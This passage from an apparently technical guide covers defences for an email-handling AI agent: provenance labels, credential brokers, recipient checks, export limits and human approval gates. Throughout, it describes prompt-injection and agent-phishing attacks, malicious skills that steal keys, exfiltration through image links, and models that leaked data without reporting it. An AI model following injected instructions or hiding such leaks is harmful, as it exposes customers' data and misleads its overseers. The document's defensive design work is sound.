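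Reading the agent's explanations would not have reliably caught the leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 of the 120 sessions and never described what they did as an exception to the policy. The researchers captured each call before it ran, so they measured what the models tried to send. They used one invented task and one session for each combination of model, pressure and policy, which is too little to rank the models.

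Labels can help here if they record who may receive the data as well as where it came from. In FIDES, a piece of data can carry the set of people allowed to read it. If the agent combines two pieces with reader sets A and B, only people in both sets (A ∩ B) may read the result, and the agent may send it only if every recipient is among them. The courier isn't a permitted reader of contract values, so the policy check would block a booking only if it contained them.

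Dong and colleagues propose a more specific monitor, which checks where a value came from, the purpose of the task, the destination and the field the value would fill. An occupation might be acceptable in a support request but not in a request to a marketing service. The monitor recognises exact copies and conversions that the owner has registered, such as "premium" for an income of $175,000, but it would not detect a paraphrase.

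They have barely tested the monitor. They replayed calls based on 12 existing sessions, and it blocked all 12 calls that copied the whole profile. In a mixed set, it blocked nine forbidden calls and allowed three permitted ones. As they acknowledge, these replays check that the software works as written, and a real test would put the monitor inside a running agent.

### Fixed rules or a model as judge

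A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and Maya can find out why it blocked an email. But it depends on labels that somebody has to supply. Some are easy to supply. The gateway can use DMARC and the directory to label the sender of an email, and it can treat the sender and recipients as the people allowed to read it. Neither method is perfect. Dan may forward the stranger's text in an email of his own, so a trusted sender doesn't guarantee trusted content. Costa and colleagues also point out that people may have shared an email more widely than its header suggests.

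Fixed rules also fail on steps nobody foresaw. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a website emails the user a login code with an instruction for the agent to enter it on a confirmation page. The instruction comes from outside, but the user's task requires it. A rule against following any instruction in an email would block the login, whereas a model can identify the step as part of the task.

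In a test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, 45.4% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and the full system reduced this to 5.1%. Removing the checks on where arguments came from raised the success rate to 24.0%. Removing the judge that grants missing permissions hardly changed the attack rate, but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack instead of 44.3%.

They also tried replacing the fixed checks with a judge that reviewed every call. The judge's prompt can label each argument as coming from the user, a named tool or the model itself. With this judge, 7.0% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 42.0% of its tasks, both slightly worse than the full system. Runs took 3.6 times as long as with no defense, compared with 1.8 times for the full system. The small difference in attack success could be due to chance, but the extra time is a clear drawback.

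The results favour using fixed checks for sensitive arguments and a judge only for cases those checks don't cover. But in AgentLAB, attackers scattered their instructions so that the harmful action looked like a necessary step, and Li and colleagues report that this can lead a judge to grant permissions that are too broad. Maya could let a judge decide whether the agent may search another folder, but keep a fixed rule for where customer data can go.

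### Why provenance doesn't stop agent phishing

All these systems trust the user's request. ToolFence assumes that the request is authenticated and that the attacker can't change it, and FIDES labels the user's message as trusted by default. In agent phishing, however, the attacker writes the request. When the stranger asks the agent to send the customer export to his own Gmail address, the address is correctly labeled "from the requester", so a rule that accepts recipients named by the requester will accept it.

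A similar case appeared by accident in the ToolFence tests. Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorised calls, and ToolFence wrongly allowed five of them with all its checks on. All five came from a single banking task in which the user's request itself gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". The researchers call this an intrinsic limitation, because a check on origin can't distinguish an account the user chose from one that a fraudster persuaded the user to name.

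The label therefore has to include the requester's trust level. An address Maya gave while signed in would count as level 3 and one from the stranger's email as level 1, so Maya's table would still deny the stranger the export.

The company also has to decide which messages count as requests. If Maya tells the agent to answer colleagues' emails and the software treats every email as untrusted content, it will block the real Dan when he asks for a file. The gateway therefore has to classify each email by the sender's verified identity before the model reads it. Dan's email can start its own request at level 2, while the stranger's can only get the answers that Maya's table gives to anyone.

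## How can an agent use credentials without handing them over?

Rule 6 in Maya's table stops the agent from reading or sending passwords and keys, whoever asks. But the agent needs a CRM key to count this week's renewals. The rule and the task are compatible because "retrieving a credential" can mean either using the key or disclosing it as text. Most tasks, including Maya's request for the renewal count, only require the agent to use the key.

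*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key pasted into a prompt can end up in conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages. Anyone who finds a copy can use the key without going through the agent, so Maya's rules no longer apply.

A few tasks require a person to see the credential itself, such as typing the office Wi-Fi password into a visitor's laptop. In these cases, the agent can tell the employee which entry to open in the company's password manager, and the employee can sign in and read it there.

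### A credential broker, step by step

A credential broker is a service that holds secrets and uses them for the agent. Suppose Maya, signed in to the company chat, asks how many customers renewed this week:

1. The agent names the action, a count of renewals in the CRM. It has no key to include.
2. The broker takes Maya's name and trust level from the gateway's record and runs the policy check. Rule 3 allows the call.
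3. If the answer had been "ask", the broker would wait for the right person to approve.
4. The broker adds the CRM key to the call and sends it to the CRM's registered address.
5. The broker receives the CRM's answer, checks that it doesn't contain the key, and passes the number to the agent.

Agent Vault, an open-source broker made by Infisical, handles the fourth step without changes to the agent's tools. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* uses a call to GitHub as an example. The agent holds a placeholder instead of the GitHub token and puts the placeholder in the request. Network settings send the request to the broker, which identifies the agent, finds the rule for GitHub's address, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. OneCLI, another open-source broker, also gives agents placeholder keys.

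Infisical advises running the broker on a separate machine from the agent. Two containers on one machine share an operating-system kernel, so an attacker who compromises the kernel could reach the secrets. Agent Vault replaces the placeholder with the real secret wherever it appears in the outgoing request. If that includes the body, an attacker could get the agent to post the placeholder as a GitHub comment, and the broker would publish the real token. A broker can avoid this by adding the secret only in the field where the service expects it.

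The rules Infisical describes depend on the agent and the destination, so a request from the stranger would get the same token as one from Maya. With Clawvisor, a broker that owners can host themselves, the agent declares a task and the owner approves it. The broker then runs the calls that fit the task, but asks the owner again about any marked for individual approval. Each call also has fields for what triggered it and which outside content influenced it.

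However, the agent fills in those fields itself, so an agent misled by the stranger's email could report that its user had made the request. Clawvisor also uses a language model to check the agent's stated reason for each call. According to its documentation, agents should not write that the user asked for something, because the checking model can't distinguish a true claim from an injected one. The broker therefore still needs a trustworthy record from the gateway of who made the request.

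Many websites require a login page, where a broker can't just add a key to a call. According to 1Password's documentation for its Claude integration, the agent asks for a login and the user approves it in 1Password's desktop app. 1Password then fills in the password, but only on a page that matches the website saved with it. Claude stops reading the page until 1Password has submitted the form. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the password before Claude starts reading again. Access ends with the session, or after nine hours at most. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* lists the feature as a beta for paid plans on macOS.

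Checking that the page matches the website saved with the password should prevent the leaks seen in CredLeakBench, where agents typed passwords into fake login pages. This account relies on the companies' own descriptions of their product, and 1Password says its guarantees don't cover what the agent does after signing in.

### When every skill reads the same file

OpenClaw stored keys in a plaintext file with none of these protections. *MalTool* (2026) explains that an installed tool can read such a file because the tool inherits the agent's access to the file system.

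Attackers exploited this in a campaign called ClawHavoc. According to Auth0, they uploaded skills disguised as crypto wallets, YouTube utilities and Google Workspace integrations to ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and nearly all targeted the key file. Security researchers first found 341 malicious skills, and by February the number had passed 800, about a fifth of the marketplace. Keys that users had deleted could still be in backup files. With a broker, a malicious skill would find no keys to copy, although it might still make calls through the broker.

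Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* (4 February 2026) counted the permissions requested by 1,937 community skills on ClawHub. Of these skills, 336 (17%) requested access to Google Workspace and 170 (9%) to Microsoft 365. More than 127 asked for private keys or passwords, in some cases the master password to a password manager. Cyera says that once a user grants access, the agent reuses it without asking again for each action.

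Cyera sells data security products, so it benefits if readers find these numbers alarming. The count also covers the access that skills request, not how they use it, and a mail skill has good reason to request mail access. Requests for raw keys are more worrying, because a broker or a limited token could often replace the key.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit found credentials in shell settings, in workspace files and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The new design puts a proxy beside each agent to hold the keys, restrict where requests can go, and cap their number and size.

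### What a broker can't protect

Kenney and colleagues, who work for the vendor Corvic AI, tested their company's broker on 27 September 2026, and it passed all 16 security checks. In one check, the agent's code called GitHub successfully without containing a token. They found no secrets in the program's environment variables or in 12 common storage locations. They also sent requests to three services that repeat back whatever they receive, and none returned a credential.

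One connector still failed because the broker put the key in a header when the service expected it in the web address. The key didn't leak, but the agent couldn't do its job. The checks are useful evidence that the broker kept keys out of the places the researchers searched. But the researchers ran only a few checks and didn't test redirects or attack the agent with injected instructions.

They also scored the risks out of 25, before and after adding a broker. The score for secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4, but the score for connectors with too much power fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements, not measurements, but the difference makes sense because hiding a key that can delete records doesn't prevent it from being used to delete them.

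Hiding the key therefore doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. If the stranger persuades the agent to export the customer list and no policy check stops the call, the broker will add the key and return the file, and the customer data will leak even though the key stays secret.

A broker also puts many credentials in one place. Composio (2026), which hosts connections between agents and other services, reported a breach in May. The attacker got in through an internal agentic tool and eventually ran code in the environment where Composio executes tool calls. The breach leaked 5,001 GitHub connections, and the attacker probably had access to a cache of 5,241 Composio API keys. Composio revoked many of the tokens it held for customers, but for most connections that used another service's API key, customers had to replace the key themselves.

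### Tokens that expire and name one action

An API key often works until someone replaces it, so a thief may have months to use it, whereas a short-lived token expires by itself. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that issues a new token whenever one agent passes work to another. The token covers only that part of the task and works only with the receiving agent's identity, so someone who steals it can't use it from another program. This design doesn't stop an agent from misusing its own token before the token expires.

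The token should also allow as little as possible. Traditional OAuth permissions, called scopes, are often broad, such as read access to a user's profile. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a way to ask for something more specific. A request for one engineer to read the logs of a staging environment for two hours might look like this:

```
{
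  "type": "environment_access",
  "actions": ["read_logs"],
  "locations": ["https://staging.acme.example"],
  "identifier": "staging-eu",
  "account": "lena",
  "minutes": 120
}
```

The type determines which fields are valid. The actions, locations and identifier are standard fields, while the account and time limit are specific to this example. An object with several lists covers every combination of their values, so one with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations. To ask only to read contacts and write photos, the software must send two objects.

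A person can also use these details to see what they are approving. In Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization*, the agent's software sends the request to Auth0, which shows the details on the user's phone and issues the token only after the user approves. Auth0 recommends sending notifications through its own app rather than by email, which is more vulnerable to phishing. Another reason to avoid email is that a mail agent might open the approval link itself, though it would still have to sign in.

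Rich Authorization Requests work only if the service supports them, and each service defines its own types. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that there is no standard way to tell whether one request covers more than another. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), still a draft, proposes a way for software to look up the types a service accepts. Without it, developers have to arrange this with each service.

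### Secrets left in old emails

In the Varonis test, Pinchy found the credentials in its mailbox, so a rule on a credential vault would not have applied. Rule 6 would have applied only if the software had recognised that the emails contained keys.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the API credentials that tools need from "environmental" credentials that an agent comes across while working, such as one-time passwords in email. A mailbox can give access to other accounts even if nobody has emailed a regular password. In the Composio breach, the attacker, who had stolen access to employees' Gmail accounts, used emailed sign-in links to get into other systems.

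A company can start by searching its mailboxes for old secrets. It should replace each key it finds and put the new one in the broker. Deleting the email isn't enough, because other people may have copies, but those copies are harmless once the old key no longer works.

Login codes and password-reset links will keep arriving by email. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* recommends hiding them and requiring extra verification before anyone can read them, which restricts a mail agent as well as an intruder. The author's company, Material, sells software that does this.

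Software can also scan for secrets in search results before the model sees them, and again in outgoing messages. The available tests cover source code and web traffic, not email. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared nine scanners on web applications. The best overall, SecretSifter, found 77.8% of the credentials, and 86.3% of its alerts were correct. Another, Titus, found only 20.6%. *SecretSifter* (2026), a paper by that tool's developer, gives reasons to be cautious about such results. Its benchmark came from one organisation, and the developer already knew which kinds of credentials occurred there.

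Small details can also make a scanner miss credentials. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) reports that one scanner found over 99% of keys in ten kinds of surrounding text but only 52% when the key ended in a hyphen, though few real keys do. Mishra also found that a different fault made Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, miss most types of credential when certain characters followed them. Passwords in emails may be even harder to detect, because people write them in ordinary sentences, where they have no recognisable format.

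Language models may help sort real secrets from false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model achieved an F1 score, which accounts for both missed secrets and false alarms, of 0.985 out of 1. But half of the 3,000 test strings were real secrets. If only 1% of strings were secrets, a model that found 98.5% of them and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless strings would raise about three false alarms for every two correct ones.

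A false alarm in search results may do little harm, because the software can redact the suspicious string and show the agent the rest of the email. For outgoing mail, the software can hold the message for a person to check. The broker can also look for exact copies of the keys it holds, with almost no false alarms. None of these methods is reliable enough alone, because an agent could send a key with spaces between the characters, and a forgotten password may match no pattern and not be stored in the broker.

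Limiting mailbox search works even if a secret goes unrecognised. Maya can restrict requests at levels 0 and 1 to the thread they arrived in. For a colleague at level 2, the agent can search only messages that the colleague sent or received. Someone who had taken over Dan's mailbox would then learn nothing new from the agent's search. The stranger's request for staging credentials would have found none, unless they were already in his own thread. The restriction also makes the agent less useful. If a supplier asks about last month's invoice in a new email, the agent has to pass the question to a person.

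### Staging access during an outage

Suppose Lena, an engineer, is trying to fix an outage and needs to read the logs in the staging environment. Maya has added a tenth rule, which lets engineers at level 3 or above request staging access for their own accounts, subject to approval by the engineer in charge that night. Biometric Update describes a process for dashboard access that Maya can adapt:

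1. Lena signs in to the company chat and asks the agent for access. The gateway records her identity, and the staff directory links it to her staging account.
2. The agent prepares a request for two hours of access to the logs, and Lena confirms it.
3. The policy check applies the tenth rule and sends the request to the engineer in charge, who approves it.
4. A separate provisioning service reads the account, environment and time limit from the approved record, not from the agent's message. It checks that Lena is still an engineer and that the approver still has authority over staging. Then it gives Lena's account the access.
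5. The agent checks that Lena's account can actually open the logs and sends her the link. If another restriction still blocks her, it tells her so and refers the problem to the access team.
6. After two hours, the provisioning service removes the access.

The provisioning service holds the only credential that can change access. The agent's credential can check permissions but not grant them, so an urgent message or a hidden instruction can't get the agent to grant access without approval. Lena signs in as herself, and the staging system records her actions under her name. If the agent had emailed her a shared key, the log might have shown only the key, and the key would have stayed in her mailbox after the outage.

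The stranger gains little by pretending to be Lena. His Gmail message gets level 1, so the tenth rule doesn't apply. Even if a mistake let his request through, the service would give the real Lena's account access, and he can't sign in to that account. An attacker who had already taken over her account could still benefit, so Maya could require a passkey tap for a more sensitive system.

This process depends on the sign-in and provisioning systems, which could also go down in an outage, so the company needs an emergency account that a person can open without the agent. Some older systems have only one shared password and can't give Lena her own account. For those systems, the broker can use the password to run an approved command and return the output to her.

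## How should email to new recipients and exports of customer data be restricted?

A credential broker can keep the CRM key secret, but it doesn't stop the agent from emailing customer records to a stranger. Nobody can reliably recall an email once it reaches an outside server, so the company needs a check just before sending. Varonis suggests stopping the agent from starting email conversations with addresses it "has not previously corresponded with", or requiring human approval for the first email to any address. To implement this, Maya needs a procedure for checking recipients and a precise definition of "corresponded".

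### The recipient check, step by step

Suppose Dan, signed in to the company chat, asks the agent to email a project update to a consultant and copy in the project's mailing list. The policy check would go through six steps:

1. It collects every recipient from the To, Cc and Bcc fields and from the envelope that mail servers use for delivery. It replaces the mailing list with its members. If it can't see who belongs to an outside list, it treats the list as a first-time recipient, meaning an outside address to which the company hasn't deliberately written before.
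2. It compares each address with the staff directory. An exact match is a colleague. Every other address counts as outside, even an unlisted one at the company's own domain.
3. It looks up each outside address in the company's record of sent mail.
4. It inspects the subject line, text, quoted messages, attachments and links for sensitive data, and takes into account what the model has read during the session. A file it can't open, such as a password-protected archive, counts as sensitive.
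5. It works out an answer for each recipient and applies the strictest one to the whole email.
6. It sends the email, holds it for a person or refuses it. If anyone changes the recipients, text or files while the email is waiting, the check starts again.

Let R(m) be all the recipients of email m after step 1, k(a) the company's history with address a, c(m) the most sensitive data in the email, and t the requester's trust level. The answer for the whole email is then

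D(m) = max d(k(a), c(m), t), taken over every a in R(m),

where allow < ask < deny. One unknown address in a long Cc field is therefore enough to hold the email.

For a signed-in salesperson such as Dan, Maya might choose these answers for outside addresses:

| Recipient | Public information | Internal documents | Customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Allow | Ask Dan | Ask the head of sales |
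| First-time, but wrote to the company first | Allow, as a reply | Ask Dan | Deny until someone confirms the address |
| First-time, new conversation | Ask Dan | Ask Dan | Deny until someone confirms the address |

Asking Dan is useful even though he made the request, because he can catch an address that the model invented or took from someone else's text.

The recipient check must also cover hidden recipients, such as those in Bcc. Nylas, which sells software for connecting applications to mailboxes, offers a rule that blocks outgoing mail by recipient, including Bcc and envelope addresses. A developer who writes the check by hand can easily miss these. Nylas advises checking To, Cc and Bcc in its guide to prompt injection, but the guide's sample code checks only the To field, so an agent built from it could send copies to anyone through Cc or Bcc.

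### What counts as a known recipient?

There are two plausible ways to define a known recipient:

- Loose: the company has received mail from the address or sent mail to it.
- Strict: a person at the company has written to the address, or has approved an email to it.

In the Varonis test, the stranger requested the customer export from a Gmail address, so that address was already in the mailbox when the agent handled the request. Under the loose definition, this made him a known recipient, and the agent could have replied with the file. The reply would have waited for approval under the strict definition, because nobody at the company had ever written to him.

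The word "initiating" in Varonis's advice leaves a similar gap, because a reply doesn't initiate a conversation. Varonis's alternative, requiring approval before any first-time send, covers replies and is the safer option.

Mail that the agent sends by itself shouldn't make a recipient known either. Rule 1 in Maya's table lets anyone ask about opening hours. If the agent's answer made the sender known, a stranger could ask about opening hours one day and request the export the next. The same applies to out-of-office messages.

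The software therefore has to distinguish mail that people sent or approved from mail the agent sent without approval. This is easier if the agent has its own address, as Nylas recommends, because its sent mail then stays out of employees' mailboxes. The policy check can search those mailboxes for recipients whom employees chose to contact, then add the recipients of agent emails that someone approved. AgentMail, a service that gives agents their own inboxes, separates replies to an agent's messages from unsolicited mail, which helps with sorting incoming mail. But a reply to an automatic message doesn't show that a person chose the recipient.

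Gmail has used a definition of this kind for years to warn people about mistakes. Google (2017) introduced a warning for replies to outside addresses that were neither in the user's contacts nor among the people the user regularly dealt with, which is a stricter test than having exchanged one message. Google's current instructions exempt addresses in the company directory or the user's contact lists. A loose list does limited harm in Gmail because the person writing the email still decides whether to send it. If an agent sent email without a person watching, the same list would act as permission to send.

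### Why one harmless exchange isn't enough

Even the strict definition has a weakness, because people often email strangers. Suppose a stranger asks the sales team for a brochure and a salesperson sends him one, which makes him a known recipient. If known recipients could be sent anything, he could get customer data by sending one email and waiting a few days.

The agent should treat an address as approved only for the kinds of data that someone at the company has already decided to send there. A salesperson's decision to send someone a brochure, for example, doesn't authorize the agent to send that person customer records. For those, the head of sales should approve the specific recipient and purpose, such as "the auditor, for this year's audit", and the approval should expire when the work ends.

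Expiry matters because the person behind an address can change. A consultant may lose control of her account, or her firm may close and let its domain lapse, after which someone else can register it and receive her mail. Maya could treat an address as new again after a year without contact. That would cause some unnecessary questions, but few if the company writes to most partners more than once a year.

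### Fixed allowlists and recipients taken from the thread

Maya could avoid these questions about history by writing a fixed list of permitted recipients. In the version Nylas documents, ordinary code compares each recipient's domain with the list and refuses the whole email if any domain is missing. A list containing only the company's domain and one customer's would have blocked both Varonis leaks, because the stranger used Gmail. If a customer also used Gmail, adding gmail.com would also allow email to the stranger, so Maya would need to list that customer's full address instead.

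An allowlist also doesn't check whether a permitted recipient should have a particular file. AgentMail suggests limiting a customer-facing agent to existing customers, but the agent could still leak one customer's contract to another. Nylas acknowledges that its check can miss a wrong recipient at an allowed domain. It recommends logging at least 14 days of trial runs, in which the agent writes emails without sending them, and reviewing the recipients by hand. The sample code for these trials returns only the To addresses, so a reviewer would need to add the Cc and Bcc addresses.

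A fixed list of allowed recipients works best for agents that write to few people. Nylas says most internal agents need fewer than 20 addresses, but gives no source for the figure. For a sales agent that contacts new prospects, it recommends replacing the list with human approval for first contact with a new domain. However, approving one prospect at gmail.com would then approve everyone with a gmail.com address.

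Nylas describes a different method for replies, in which the software fetches the original message, reads its sender and Reply-To fields, and permits only those addresses. The model writes the text but can't choose who receives it. If the email contains a hidden instruction to copy in records@archive.example, the software leaves that address off the recipient list.

Like a provenance label, this method doesn't stop a dishonest sender, since a reply to the stranger correctly goes to his own Gmail address. The sender also writes the Reply-To field, which DMARC doesn't check, so an email can come from one address and direct replies to another. The policy check should therefore look up the Reply-To address like any other recipient.

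The table compares the three methods, assuming that the allowlist contains full addresses and that no other rule applies.

| Situation | Fixed allowlist | Recipients from the thread | History of deliberate contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger asks for the export from Gmail | Blocked | Allowed | Held |
| A hidden instruction adds an outside address to a reply | Blocked | Blocked | Held |
| A supplier on good terms asks for the customer list | Allowed if listed | Allowed | Held, if history counts separately for each kind of data |
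| Dan wants to write to a new prospect | Blocked | Doesn't apply | Held |

Maya can combine these three methods. Taking recipients from the thread suits routine replies, because the model doesn't need to choose who receives them. The history check covers new conversations and replies that contain anything sensitive. A fixed list suits an agent with a narrow job, such as sending invoices to the accountant.

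The agent may not need to send email at all. If it saves drafts for a person to read and send, Maya can leave out the sending tool. This takes the person some time for each email, and they still have to check the address.

### The customer-export rule

With the recipient check in place, an email from Dan's real work address could still produce a spreadsheet of 247 customers in his inbox. The attachment would then stay there, where a later intruder or another search by the agent could find it. The export rule should therefore control how the file travels as well as who may have it:

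1. If the requester is below level 2, the policy check denies the export. The agent replies that employees can request customer data by signing in to the company chat.
2. If the requester is at level 2 or above, the policy check looks up their current role. It denies the request unless they belong to sales or own the company.
3. The gateway asks the requester in the company chat to confirm the report and its purpose.
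4. Ordinary software creates the file with only the columns that purpose requires.
5. The software saves it in the company's file store, gives access only to the requester's staff account and sets an expiry date.
6. The agent sends the requester a link. Opening it requires signing in to that account.

This replaces the delivery in rule 4 of Maya's table, where the file went to Dan's company email. Exports to outside addresses still need approval from the head of sales.

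In the Varonis test, "Dan" said he needed the export for a quarterly business review presentation. The real Dan could probably make his slides from totals by customer tier, without 247 phone numbers. Step 4 would give him those totals, which would do much less damage if leaked.

Requiring a sign-in to open the file also protects the data when an earlier check fails. If the software mistakes the stranger for Dan and emails him the link, the stranger can't open the file because he has no account. The company can also withdraw access before anyone opens the file, and the file store records who opens it. An attacker who has taken over Dan's account can still download the file, and the company no longer controls the downloaded copy.

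The link itself must not grant access. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes a risk in Microsoft's OneDrive, which can create links that let anyone who has them download a file without signing in. If Maya's software used that kind of link, sending it to the stranger would be no safer than attaching the spreadsheet.

The rule is inconvenient for the real Dan if he has lost access to his work account, because he can't open the file from his private Gmail, even for an honest reason. The company should first restore his work account, which he needs for the rest of his work anyway.

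### Size limits and repeated small requests

Maya may want to let sales staff see a few customer records without the full export procedure. She could require the procedure only for requests that cover more than 25 customers. But someone who wants all 247 can then make ten requests, each within the limit.

The software should therefore count what a requester has already received. Let P be the customers whose records Dan has received over the past seven days, N the customers in his new request and L the limit. The full procedure applies when

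|P ∪ N| > L.

Each customer counts once in the union, so Dan can open the same 20 records every morning without reaching the limit. The data connector should keep the count, since the model may not have a record of earlier requests. Maya should keep a second count for each outside destination. Otherwise, ten employees could each send 25 records to the same consultant.

A limit on the number of emails doesn't prevent an agent from exporting customer data. Nylas suggests starting with limits of 50 emails an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox, mainly to stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. But one email with an attachment can carry the whole customer list. Even at one customer per email, the agent could send 200 of the 247 records on the first day and the rest on the next.

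Totals can leak information too if the groups are small. If the agent will count customers by town, size and renewal month, Dan can narrow his question until only one customer matches. Maya could have the connector withhold any total that covers fewer than, say, five customers.

### Other ways for data to leave

An agent that can't attach a file may have other tools that send the same data out. Each needs the same check of recipients and contents:

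- **Shared files.** Giving an outside address access to a document sends it the contents. Access can also come first, when the agent writes customer names into a document that a consultant can already open. The policy check therefore has to look up who can read a document before the agent edits it.
- **Calendar invitations.** An invitation delivers its title, description and list of guests to everyone invited. The recipient check should treat the guests as recipients and the description as the text of an email.
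- **Forwarding settings.** A single change to a mailbox can send copies of future messages to an outside address, with no further call to the sending tool. Maya should deny this to the agent, or reserve it for the owner at level 4 as rule 7 does for the agent's own rules.
- **Images loaded from the web.** If the agent puts stolen data in the web address of an image, the recipient's mail program passes it to whoever runs the site when they open the email.

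The last route can work even when the recipient is the user. Willison reports that Copilot Cowork, an agent for Microsoft's office software, could email the user's inbox without approval. A successful prompt injection could put an external image in such a message, and opening the message could leak file links to the attacker. A rule that exempts internal mail from inspection would not prevent this, so the software should remove external images from everything the agent writes.

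Some products treat these routes separately. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, Cowork shows the user a detailed approval card before it creates an Outlook mail rule. Anthropic's *Gmail* lists "create_filter" alongside the tools for sending, replying and forwarding. Gmail filters can forward mail, but the list doesn't specify whether Claude's tool can set that up, so an owner who restricts only the sending tools should check.

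### Harmful mail to colleagues

The agent can also do harm without sending data outside the company. The stranger could ask it to pass an urgent invoice to the accounts department, and the accountant would then receive the stranger's payment link in an email from the company's own agent. Varonis warns that mail from a trusted internal account gets past both technical filters and people's suspicion.

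Varonis offers the rule on new recipients as the simplest control for this problem, but the rule fits it poorly. The agent emails colleagues most, so the recipient check will class the accountant as known. The invoice also contains no company secrets.

Maya needs a rule based on who triggered the email. For requests at levels 0 and 1, the agent shouldn't write to colleagues in its own words. Instead, it can put the original message in a queue for accounts, with the stranger's address visible and the links disabled. The accountant then judges an invoice from an unknown Gmail account as she would without the agent. For a verified colleague's request, the agent can write the email but should name the person who asked for it.

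### What mail products do by default

The large AI companies have mostly built their controls around asking the user. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* reports that in September 2026, Claude asked by default before sending, answering or forwarding a Gmail message. That default has since weakened on several plans. A 22 October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

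In Claude's Auto mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. Claude can send email without asking unless the check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users can switch to Manual mode, or set a tool to "Always ask" where that option exists. On Team and Enterprise plans, owners decide whether members may let Claude send without asking each time.

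The table sets Claude beside three other products, as their makers describe them.

| Product | Default before sending email | How the user can relax or lose the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with Gmail | Asks each time outside Auto mode | Auto mode replaces the user with an automated check |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Asks, with a preview of the email | "Don't ask again" covers similar actions in the same conversation |
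| ChatGPT | Runs low-risk actions and may ask about or deny riskier ones, which can include email | "Allow all actions", where an app or account offers it |
| Gemini Spark | Designed to ask before sending | Google doesn't guarantee that its safeguards will work |

Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* doesn't define a "similar" action, so if Maya chooses "Don't ask again" while emailing Dan, she can't tell from that description whether a later email to an outsider would still need approval. According to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*, Teams posts, meetings and document sharing also "typically" pause for approval.

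OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists emails, invitations and changes to sharing settings among the actions that may need more review, but a prompt isn't guaranteed for every email. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a prompt in June 2026 that let the reviewer read the exact message before allowing it. Members of company-managed workspaces can't save "Always allow" as their answer to these prompts.

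Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* describes an experimental agent that is meant to ask before it sends messages or edits shared documents. Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, because a user who is offline may be unable to stop a mistake.

None of these four makers' help articles describes a separate rule for first-time recipients, or a stricter rule for tasks started by an outsider's email. Their defaults depend on the action and the user's settings. Those defaults are reasonable for a personal assistant whose user types every request, but the products are moving beyond typed requests. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that a task can start whenever a new Gmail message arrives, and that it pauses if an action needs approval. The stranger could start such a task by emailing Maya. If ChatGPT asked her to approve the reply,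 she would still have to notice that the address wasn't Dan's.

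## Does human approval work, and how much convenience do these rules cost?

Several of Maya's rules return "ask", which holds the agent's tool call at an approval gate until a named person accepts or rejects it. Suppose Dan, signed in to the company chat, asks the agent to email this week's customer export to a consultant the company already works with. Rule 5 sends the decision to Priya, the head of sales. Her approval adds protection only if she has the facts to judge the request and nobody else can respond in her place.

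### Who approves, and what they see

The approver should not be the requester. Dan can confirm that he asked for the export, which helps if the agent invented an address, but he can't give a second opinion on his own request. If an attacker controls his account, the attacker will confirm the request too. When Priya wants an export herself, her request should go to Maya.

The agent must not be able to answer either. Biometric Update warns that a record of approval means nothing if the agent can click the approve button itself. An agent working in Priya's browser could do that whenever approval takes only a click, because she is already signed in there. Requiring a passkey tap on her phone prevents this, provided the agent can't use the passkey.

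Priya's screen should show:

- who made the request, and how the gateway verified them
- every recipient's full address, and when someone at the company last chose to write to it
- the exact text and attachments, with the number of customers and the columns included
- where the data in the attachments came from
- any limits that came with the task, such as "totals only"

An approval prompt can easily leave out where the data came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note gets the agent to copy the full invoice rows into "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the next step gives the user no reason to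 refuse.

Ordinary software should fill in the approval screen from its own records. OWASP (2025), a foundation that publishes security guidance, reports that confident, polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions, and includes this problem in its ten main risks for agents. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, point out that an agent's reason can sound sensible while describing the wrong file or omitting an outside destination. In their design, software checks the agent's claims against independently held facts. It can refuse an action if a claim is false, but it never grants the agent new permissions because of a claim.

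### Binding the approval to one email

Priya approves one finished email, not Dan's general aim of keeping the consultant informed. Software can enforce this with the fingerprint method from UT Austin's lecture, which also suits scheduled jobs. For Dan's email, it would work as follows:

1. The software prepares the whole email and computes its fingerprint, a short code that changes if the recipients, text or files change.
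2. Priya reads the email and accepts it. The software stores the fingerprint with her verified identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a random number that it will accept only once.
3. Just before sending, the software computes the fingerprint again. It stops if the two differ, the time has run out or the number has already been used.
4. It checks facts that can change outside the email, such as who belongs to a mailing list.
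5. It sends the email and logs the identifier that the mail server returns.

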